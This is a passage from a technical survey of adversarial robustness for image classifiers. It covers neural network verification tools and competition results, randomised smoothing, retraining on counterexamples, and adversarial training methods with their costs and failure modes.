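Better limits reduce the need to split. Instead of a highest value, a verifier can store a straight line that the neuron's output never exceeds. When z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.05. Applied to both neurons, this gives

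y ≤ 0.5(x − 1) + 0.05 + 0.5(1 − x) + 0.05 = 0.1

The terms containing x cancel, which completes the proof without splitting. Unlike the intervals, the lines preserve the fact that one neuron's input rises as the other's falls.

α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which won the 2026 competition, combines these ideas. It passes linear limits through the network and uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes that make them tightest. Where this isn't enough, it splits neurons into their positive and negative cases, builds each split into the limits, and processes many cases together on a graphics card.

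### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Eight teams entered the competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 specifications (94%) in the 2026 main track. It proved 1,982, found counterexamples to 1,182 and gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 settled and no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

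The networks entered ranged from about a hundred parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. But the number of parameters alone says little about difficulty, because some of the VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel vary. The number of inputs that can change matters at least as much:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
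|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Database and video-streaming systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the ones Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Some of those checks originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check. The 80% for CIFAR-100 understates what verifiers can do, because the test's organisers had removed the images that were easy to verify. Transformers, the design behind language models, are still hard to verify. The designers of one set of image-classifying transformers in the competition shrank them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible.

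Finding counterexamples is much easier than proving that there are none. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, runs PGD and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but 544 proofs, 27% as many. It ran without a graphics card, which accounts for some of the gap in proofs.

When a verifier runs out of time on some images, it can only give a range for the network's robust accuracy. Kaulen trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255. It proved the smaller network correct on 66.0% of the images and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider network, the figures were 60.3% and 14.3%, so its range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network has the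 lower proven accuracy but could still be more robust.

Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and another tool gave 58. A report that a property holds, given without a proof, is much harder to check than a counterexample. If the report is false and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed. The organisers therefore include some specifications whose answers they know in advance, and others with hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. In the longer term, they want to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the network in use rounds its numbers.

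### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify directly. It builds a new classifier from an existing network by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and returning the most common label.

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that an attacker must move an image at least a certain distance to change this answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the most common label to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half, that L2 distance is σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

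Random sampling can support a worst-case guarantee here because the noise is part of the classifier. A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies given each label can't change abruptly. The guarantee doesn't cover the original network without the noise. Because the tester estimates p from a sample, the guarantee also holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

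The guaranteed distances are small. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an L2 distance of 0.58 covers changing every value by about 2.7/255, a third of the usual L∞ budget. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guaranteed distances are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

### When the specification is wrong

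A proof guarantees only what its specification states. The digit network in the previous section had a proof that it would keep its original labels, but the proof didn't help once a researcher had altered the digits so that those labels were wrong. Most robustness specifications cover only inputs close to one particular image, so proving a thousand of them does not directly guarantee anything about the next photograph. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient.

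Specifications for less artificial changes also have gaps. One set in the competition concerns a classifier that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The set's designers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all the lists. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but the box may leave out rewordings that nobody thought of and include sentences with a different meaning.

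The image generators in the table raise the oracle problem again. Each is supposed to draw a vehicle at a requested distance, and the specification requires a second network's estimate of the distance in the picture to be close to the requested one. If the second network's errors match the generator's, a verifier can prove that the specification holds for every allowed input even though the vehicle is drawn at the wrong distance.

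## What does retraining on a batch of counterexamples change?

The simplest way to use counterexamples in training is batch retraining. Developers collect a set of failures, label each one correctly, add the set to the training data and retrain the network. Unlike in adversarial training, the set stays fixed while the network learns.

The correct labels are easiest to get from a simulator, which chooses what a picture shows before drawing it.

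### Retraining on rendered road scenes

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) retrained squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around the cars in a road scene. Their program describes each scene with 14 numbers. Four specify the background and the car models, six specify the positions of up to three cars, and four set the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The program then pastes pictures of cars onto one of 35 backgrounds. Each background is marked with where cars may stand and how large they should look at the near and far ends, so the program can scale a car to fit any position. Because the program places each car, it can also compute the correct boxes.

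Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars that the network finds. A scene counts as a counterexample if either is below 75%. With at most three cars in a scene, missing one is enough, because recall is then at most two thirds.

Dreossi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing scenes:

- Uniform random sampling gives every possible scene the same chance.
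- A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills the space more evenly than random points do.
- Cross-entropy sampling starts at random and shifts towards the kinds of scene that have caused failures.
- Random sampling with a distance rule keeps a counterexample only if it is at least 0.5 away from the others. Each difference in background or car model adds 1 to the distance. Moving one car by 0.3 across the road and 0.3 along it adds only 0.42, which is too little.

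The researchers first trained the network on 1,500 random scenes. It had a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 98.4% on 750 others. They then used each sampler to collect 1,500 counterexamples, half for retraining and half for testing. For comparison, they trained a network with ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training images. The table shows the average gains over the original network on the five test sets of counterexamples (one for each sampler and one mixed).

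| Added to the training data | Gain in precision (points) | Gain in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Counterexamples, Halton sequence | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Counterexamples, random with distance rule | 14.9 | 14.3 |

(The paper's text gives 14.57 points for the Halton sequence's recall, but its detailed results average 13.3.)

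Part of these gains comes from testing only on images that the original network got wrong, since almost any other network would do better on them. Suppose networks A and B each fail on 1% of images, and half of their failures are the same. On a test set made of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall.

Ordinary augmentation gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be, and retraining on the counterexamples raised precision about 10 points more. But the counterexamples also added 750 new scenes, while ordinary augmentation only altered old ones. Dreossi and colleagues did not try adding 750 random scenes instead. Only about 1% of random scenes made the network fail, so that set would have contained about eight failures, and comparing the two sets would have shown whether the gain came from the failures or just from having new scenes.

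### What happened in later rounds

In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the process three times using uniform random sampling. In each round, they collected failures of the best network so far and trained four new networks, adding failures equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set. The table shows precision on the original test set and on the failures set aside for testing in each round.

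| Network | Original test set | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | | |
| Best after round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | |
| After round 2, 8% added | 99.5% | 72.9% | 71.6% | |
| After round 2, 17% added | 99.5% | 74.2% | 72.9% | |
| After round 2, 35% added | 99.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | |
| After round 2, 50% added | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
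| After round 3, all four | 98.3–99.7% | 71.1–83.8% | 77.3–81.0% | 75.8–87.9% |

Every round of retraining improved the network on the newest counterexamples, but three of the four second-round networks got worse on those from the first round. All four third-round networks had lower precision on both older sets than the network they were meant to improve. The earlier counterexamples were still in the training data, so removing them can't have caused the decline.

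The search times are better evidence that retraining worked. The first round of failures took about 6 hours to generate, the second 14 and the third 26. The researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. Uniform random sampling takes longer when failures are rarer, so if each round collected a similar number of failures and tested scenes at a similar speed, failures had become about four times rarer by the third round. This comparison avoids the problem with networks A and B, because each network was tested with a new search of the same space. But it covers only scenes the renderer can draw, and Dreossi and colleagues did not test the networks on real photographs.

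### Error tables

A list of a thousand failures is hard to learn from, so Dreossi and colleagues summarise them in an error table. Each row is a counterexample, and each column is a feature of the scene, such as car model, road type or brightness.

For features with no natural order, the program counts recurring combinations. Of 500 counterexamples, 13 (2.6%) showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The researchers concluded that the network does not detect "white cars driving away from us in forest roads". The evidence is weak because so few counterexamples show this combination and the table leaves out scenes that the network handled correctly. The combination could be just as common in those scenes.

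For ordered features such as brightness and position, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. If all failures are dark scenes with cars anywhere on the road, position gets a large value and brightness a small one, even though brightness is the feature that matters. They state the rule that small values mark the features that matter, but then treat large values as the sign of sensitivity (0.74 for the first car's sideways position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast). Later in the paper, they interpret a similar result the opposite way. Developers should therefore test such explanations on new scenes before acting on them.

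Error tables can also direct the search. When the program concentrated on scenes identified using the table, it found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling and 287 for the Halton sequence, which doesn't use a table. Retraining on 250 images found with the table gave a precision of 74.9% on the uniform random failures, nearly as high as the 76.3% from retraining on 750 randomly found failures.

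*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) builds error tables and retraining into a toolkit that tests whole systems in a simulator. This means a requirement can apply to the car instead of the network, such as keeping a minimum distance from traffic cones. In one test, the network failed to detect the cones because the broken-down car behind them was orange. The self-driving car changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car.

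Users of the toolkit can retrain on random rows from the table, on the rows most similar to one another, or on new scenes generated from the principal component analysis. The developers recommend samplers that ignore earlier results for finding varied failures, and samplers that learn from earlier results for finding similar failures quickly. Cross-entropy sampling learns from earlier results, which may be why it raised recall so little in the road-scene experiment. The paper on the toolkit gives no new retraining results.

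### The analogy with program synthesis

Dreossi and colleagues describe their 2018 method as a case of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a way of writing programs automatically. A synthesiser proposes a program that gives the right output on every example collected so far. A checker then looks for an input on which the program violates its specification. If the checker finds one, it adds the input to the examples, and the synthesiser proposes a new program.

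Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, and the only example so far is (3, 1). The synthesiser proposes "return the first number", and the checker finds that this fails on (2, 5). The synthesiser must now find a program that works for both examples, such as one that compares the two numbers. It can't propose "return the second number", because that fails on (3, 1). Fixing a new example therefore never breaks an earlier one. If the checker can cover every input, the process also ends with a program that meets the specification for all of them.

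Batch retraining offers neither guarantee. Training lowers the average loss and doesn't require the network to get any particular example right. If developers add 120 counterexamples to 1,500 images, the counterexamples make up about 7% of the data, and the average loss can fall while the network still gets some of them wrong. Unlike the synthesiser, retraining can also fix (2, 5) but break (3, 1). The falls in precision on older failures show the same kind of tradeoff between similar images. Random search can also miss counterexamples because it doesn't cover every input.

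### Retraining on the output of fuzzing tools

The developers of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and FuzzInsight also retrained networks on the failures they found, with very different results:

| Tool | Failures added | Reported gain in accuracy | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 1–3% more than from 100 random or adversarial images | Digits |
| DLFuzz | 114 | Up to 1.8% | Digits |
| FuzzInsight | Thousands | 77.5 points on average | Fuzzed images from four datasets |

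DeepXplore added 100 of its images, labelled by a majority vote of the networks, to 60,000 digits and trained for five more epochs (passes through the training data). It compared the result with adding 100 random images or 100 adversarial ones, so the extra data and training can't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues also retrained for up to five epochs, using DLFuzz's images, but report no comparison group. Five more epochs on the original digits might have raised accuracy too.

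Both gains are surprisingly large, because the same three network designs were 98.3% to 99.0% accurate in the main DeepXplore experiments. The least accurate of them could therefore improve by only 1.7 points, less than DLFuzz's best gain. If DeepXplore led by three points, the comparison network was at most 97% accurate. Either the networks in these experiments started from a lower accuracy, or the test images were different.

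Vekariya and colleagues report by far the largest gain. They retrained each network on failures that FuzzInsight had found using one coverage measure, then tested it on failures found using the other measures. Average accuracy on those test failures rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, with gains ranging from 61.5 points on house numbers to 86.8 on handwritten digits. Accuracy on the original test images fell by an average of 0.37 points.

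The 77.5-point gain does not show that the networks can handle new kinds of failure. The original networks scored close to zero because the test consisted of their own failures. The training and test images also came from the same fuzzer, which applied the same transformations to the same original images. A network might train on a foggy copy of a traffic sign and then be tested on a rainy copy of the same sign.

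The small loss on the original test set is also less reassuring because the fuzzer used the test images as its seeds. Vekariya and colleagues call this test independent because retraining did not use the unmodified images, but it did use altered copies of them with their correct labels. On CIFAR-100, the fuzzer started from 7,400 test images that the network had classified correctly and produced 923,289 failures, about 125 per image. Training on so many altered copies should help the network keep classifying the originals correctly.

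The choice of seeds also strongly affected the results. When the fuzzer used TensorFuzz's rule, which repeatedly selects a few recent images, retraining reduced accuracy on the original test images by an average of 21 points, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. On fuzzed CIFAR-100 images, retraining raised accuracy by 24 points with this rule, compared with 84 when the fuzzer worked evenly through the originals.

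### Do repairs carry over to other failures?

Yang and colleagues tested whether retraining networks on failures found by one tool also fixes failures found by another. They retrained networks on images from the gradient attacks FGSM and PGD, then tested them on failures found by the fuzzer DeepHunter. The retrained networks were less accurate on these failures than the original networks had been (p = 0.024). They also say that training on failures found by a fuzzer doesn't fix those found by gradient attacks, but they state this only in their introduction and give no separate test of it.

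One possible reason is that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while FGSM and PGD only change pixel values directly. Yang and colleagues therefore limited DeepHunter to contrast, brightness, noise and other direct pixel changes. Training on gradient attacks helped no more against these failures than against those caused by rotation, blur and similar changes. This may be because the changes still have different patterns. Brightening an image moves all its pixels in the same direction, while a gradient attack chooses a direction for each pixel separately.

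Retraining on either fuzzed images or gradient attacks also reduced the networks' accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002). In the road-scene experiment, however, precision on ordinary scenes mostly rose. The counterexamples added to that training set were normal output from the same renderer as the test scenes, whereas fuzzers and attacks produce images unlike the ordinary test set.

Retraining can have uneven results even when training and testing use the same attacks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) studied systems that look for intrusions in network traffic, where an attack alters the record of a malicious connection so that the system classifies it as normal. Alatawi used eight attacks on one neural network to make a fixed set of altered records, then used that set to retrain fifteen classifiers, most of them not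 neural networks. Alatawi calls this adversarial training, but it is batch retraining because the records didn't change as the classifiers learned.

Retraining reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 56% to 25%, although the abstract gives the starting rate as 41%. Rates after retraining varied widely, from 3% for FGSM and 5% for PGD to 39% for the L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and 44% for ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries. Combining several classifiers without retraining them reversed this pattern, with PGD succeeding 98% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner attack only 9%. A combination of retrained classifiers stopped every attack except ZOO, which still succeeded 27% of the time.

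This doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a ninth attack. They may have learned to recognise traces of the eight attacks, since Alatawi gave the altered records their own label, "adversarial". Another classifier identified with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a record, so the attacks clearly leave traces. These traces can't be the whole explanation, because ZOO's records were among the easiest to recognise but ZOO remained the most successful attack. Alatawi also altered the records directly, without checking that real traffic could produce the altered versions.

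### Searching for failures throughout training

A batch of failures goes out of date as the network changes. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) avoids this by searching for new scenes throughout training. In its scene generators, as in the road-scene renderer, a set of numbers (here 13 to 69) determines a picture and its label. The networks learn to estimate the slope of a curved surface, pick out chairs in a room, or locate a person's joints.

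Of the 256 scenes used in each training step, 32 are random and 224 come from 16 parallel searches. Each search samples scenes around a central point and gradually moves that point towards scenes with larger errors. From time to time, the program restarts searches that find only small errors or have come too close to another search.

Nugent and Deng compared this with training on random scenes, using 5.12 million scenes in each case. To look for each network's largest error, they ran six search methods with a million tries each, and also tested the network on the worst scenes found for the others. Compared with training on random scenes, training with searches reduced the largest error found by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, depending on the task, with a geometric mean of 2.1. For joints, the largest error fell from 74 cm to 39 cm, but the median error rose from 1.6 cm to 2.7 cm. This is a good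 trade if rare large errors are dangerous, but not if typical accuracy matters most.

Other networks were trained on random scenes, with more weight given to those with the largest errors. Compared with the best of these networks, the new method reduced the largest error by a factor of 1.75, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from finding hard scenes that random sampling rarely produces. In the surface task, the searches drew 40 times as many scenes as random sampling would have from the 1% of the space they sampled most.

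The method still misses some failures. When Nugent and Deng repeated the surface task with 15 networks, the median of each network's largest error was 24.5°, but two networks had errors above 40°. The other networks averaged 15.7° of error on the scenes that caused those errors, so the failures were specific to individual training runs. The six search methods also used the same scene generator as the training, so the results don't show how well the networks would handle real photographs.

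### What would a fair test need?

A fair test would use failures from a generator that played no part in retraining. For the road-scene network, these could come from a different renderer or a set of labelled photographs. For a fuzzer, they would come from different transformations applied to different originals. The test should also search for new failures in each network separately, because a stored set of one network's failures makes every other network look better by comparison.

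The comparison network needs the same amount of added data and training. In the road-scene experiment, that would mean adding 750 random scenes. For FuzzInsight, it would mean adding the same number of foggy, blurred and brightened images, chosen regardless of whether they caused errors. Without this comparison, a developer can't tell whether searching for failures helped more than simply adding varied data would have.

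Developers should also retest the network on failures from every earlier round, as software developers rerun old tests after fixing a bug. In the road-scene experiment, the precision of one of the second-round networks rose from 59% to 72% on the newest failures but fell from 82% to 73% on the first round's, a drop that testing only on the newest failures would have missed. Testing on the images added to the training data shows whether the network learned those cases, and testing on similar images kept out of training shows whether the repair extends beyond them.

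## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training attacks the current network at every training step and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples, so it doesn't rely on outdated failures. It is one of the few defences that later attacks have not broken. But it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

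### Attack, then update

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the change. An attack searches for the inner maximum, and training searches for the outer minimum. If the inner maximum were close to zero for some image, no allowed change could fool the network on it, including changes that nobody has tried. But PGD only estimates the maximum, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network can't be fooled.

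For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed. Start each image at a random point within the budget and take seven PGD steps of size 2 to raise the loss.
3. Keep the altered images fixed, with their original labels. Compute the gradient for the weights and update them once to lower the loss.
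4. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

The third step treats the altered images as constants, although PGD would have found different ones with different weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which, for smooth functions, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. ReLU networks are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

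A linear classifier shows why the images have to be regenerated. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.2 in the correct class's score and ε is 0.1. The attack lowers the feature by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.02. If training then moves the weight to −0.1, the same stored change raises the score by 0.01, and the attack would now have to raise the feature to do harm.

The inner search takes most of the compute. Seven PGD steps need seven forward and seven backward passes, and the update needs one more of each, so training takes eight times as many passes as usual. Ten PGD steps are now common on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training update with ten steps at nine times that of an ordinary one. The figure is below eleven because the attack passes don't need gradients for the weights. Restarts aren't necessary, since each image gets a new random start each time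 it comes up again.

Robust networks also need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, though they could learn the digits with ordinary training. This is probably because a boundary that stays some distance from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

### Why clean accuracy falls

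Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A small linear example shows how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy.

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of one strong feature, with value 1 and weight 2, and 100 weak features, each with value 0.05 and weight 0.2. The classifier is correct if the score is positive. The strong feature contributes 2 and the weak ones contribute 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score is 3. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1 can reduce the score by 0.1 × (2 + 100 × 0.2) = 2.2, to 0.8. Without the weak features, the score is only 2, but the attacker can reduce it by only 0.2, to 1.8.

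Both classifiers get this image right even under attack. The difference matters on images where the strong feature is less clear:

| Value of the strong feature | All features: clean, attacked | Strong feature only: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0, 0.8 | 2.0, 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.8, −0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| −0.3 | 0.4, −1.8 | −0.6, −0.8 |

With all the features, the classifier gets all three clean images right but only one under attack. With the strong feature alone, it gets two right in both cases. The weak features correct the result for the third image, where the strong one is misleading, but an attacker can change every weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05 so that they all count towards the wrong class. Adversarial training therefore pushes their weights towards zero.

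Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, one strong feature has the correct sign in a fraction p of images, and many weak features together reveal the label almost perfectly. The attacker can change each weak feature enough to reverse its average value. Any classifier with an error rate of e on clean images then has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). If p is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 0.01 × 19 = 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

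Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) turned the trade-off into a setting that developers can adjust. Their paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits robust error into natural error, the share of unmodified images that the network gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right until somebody attacks them. For Mądry and colleagues' network under twenty PGD steps, the robust error of 54.2% consists of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error. The training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

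L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the usual loss on the unmodified image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is 0.11 + 1.13 = 1.24. A higher β puts more weight on robustness relative to clean accuracy. The second term doesn't contain the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

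### Is the trade-off inherent?

In Tsipras and colleagues' model, more data wouldn't help, because the weak features are both useful and easy to reverse. More data does help in the case that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), where the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but it takes more data to learn. One labelled example can be enough for good clean accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, so four times as many pixels would require about twice as many examples.

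The extra examples do not need labels. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that, for this model, unlabelled examples can close the gap if a classifier trained on the labelled ones is first used to predict their labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues tried this on real images in 2019. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and beat the previous best robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

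Other results also suggest part of the loss is avoidable. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), larger training sets reduced both clean and robust error on three image datasets. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that a better training recipe raised one ImageNet transformer's clean accuracy from 62.3% to 69.1% and its robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6%. Since both rose, the original network can't have been at the limit of an inherent trade-off between them.

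These results are consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which limits the best possible classifier but doesn't show how close real ones are to that limit. People read most attacked photographs correctly, so it must be largely possible for a classifier to be accurate on both clean and attacked photographs. But an ordinary network may get its last few points of clean accuracy from faint patterns that people don't use, and a robust network may have to give up those points no matter how much data it is trained on.

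Wang and colleagues found that part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images that an attack could get misclassified with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Perturbing these images less during training left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and a suitable smaller budget improved clean accuracy. Robustness fell far more when they reduced the perturbations to all the other images instead. One explanation is that an image so close to the decision boundary is almost impossible to defend at the full budget, and that trying to defend it only makes the boundary more convoluted.

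Their training method uses a smaller, fixed budget for these images. It also makes two altered versions of each image, such as a crop and a mirror image, attacks both, and blends the results. It trains the network so that its prediction for the blended image matches its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same way. Wang and colleagues report that the method balances clean and robust accuracy better than 14 earlier methods on three datasets, with networks of modest size.

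Another response is to aim for less than worst-case robustness. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to raise the probability that a model still labels an image correctly after a small random change. They sample several adversarial versions of an image and weight each in proportion to exp(−c × loss), so the versions with the highest loss count least. With c = 1 and losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally.

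They report that this consistently improves robustness to random changes. That goal is easier than resisting worst-case changes, and ordinary adversarial training already does well on it. In *PRBench* (2025), one CIFAR-100 network trained against PGD beat a network trained for random changes, or came within 0.7 points of it, on every measure of resistance to random changes. The PGD-trained network also had higher robust accuracy, 24.2% against 20.9%. Developers who expect deliberate attacks have little reason to give up worst-case robustness unless they gain noticeably more clean accuracy.

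### Cheaper training and its collapse

Because the inner search takes so much computation, researchers have tried to shorten it. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that computes the gradients for both the weights and the image changes in one backward pass. The method updates both together, repeats this several times on the same batch, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training.

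Another shortcut is to replace PGD with FGSM, which needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way in 2014 and reduced its error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they generated the test examples with FGSM too. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images had no resistance to PGD.

The network can learn to defeat the attack instead of becoming robust. The curved loss from earlier, δ − 10δ², is zero at δ = 0.1 but positive at 0.05. If training bends the loss into this shape around every image, a single FGSM step of 0.1 doesn't raise the loss, so the training loss is misleadingly low. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak in between. FGSM also produces such a narrow range of images that a network can recognise the pattern and read the correct label from it, which researchers call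 label leaking.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast Is Better than Free* that one-step training can work if the attack on each image starts from a random point within the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, while the "free" method had taken ten hours. But accuracy under PGD could still drop to almost nothing within one pass through the data while accuracy under FGSM kept rising, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting.

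Their remedy was to run PGD on a few training images from time to time and stop when accuracy fell. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) instead added a penalty that keeps the gradient at an image similar to the gradient at random points nearby, so that the loss stays close to linear around the image. Training with two steps instead of one can also help. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a large ImageNet transformer, trained with one step, that did slightly better than a medium-sized one under ten PGD steps (52.2% versus 51.5%) but had only 43.8% robust accuracy under stronger attacks. A PGD check can apparently miss a milder form of the problem. Training with two steps raised the model's accuracy under the stronger attacks to 47.6%.

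### Robust overfitting

Training with a strong attack can also fail, but more slowly. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. This happened on four datasets, including ImageNet. In ordinary training, by contrast, developers can usually continue long after the network has learned its training images without reducing test accuracy.

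The simplest remedy is to set some images aside, attack them regularly during training and keep the version of the network that does best on them. Rice and colleagues found that this alone matched nearly all the gains that newer training methods, including TRADES, had reported over plain PGD training. Those methods presumably looked better partly because researchers compared them with networks that had trained for too long. No other remedy Rice and colleagues tried, such as stronger regularisation or data augmentation, did much better on its own than stopping early.

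Later work has tried to reduce the overfitting itself. One method finds a small change to the weights that raises the adversarial loss, then trains the network to do well despite that change. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that reduces correlations between the weights. It estimates these correlations from how the neurons' outputs vary together. The paper proves that robust error on new images is at most the error on the training images plus a term that depends partly on the correlations. It also reports that the penalty improves several existing training methods, on transformers as well as older designs. Limits of this kind are usually far too loose to predict a particular network's error, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

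More training data addresses the cause directly, because a network can't memorise images it sees only once. Adding data has raised robust accuracy more than any other remedy.

### How robust are the best networks?

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has a robust accuracy of 44.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The best robust accuracy rose to 66.6% by 2021, 70.7% by 2023 and 73.7% by 2024. Most of the later gains came from larger networks and from synthetic images, generated by a model and labeled by either a classifier or the generator itself. The 2023 network used 50 million synthetic images and Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network used 300 million, compared with 50,000 real training images.

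That network still ranks first on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so the figures below are the current standings.

| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.5% | 87.3% | *VanillaBench* |
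| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | *VanillaBench* |

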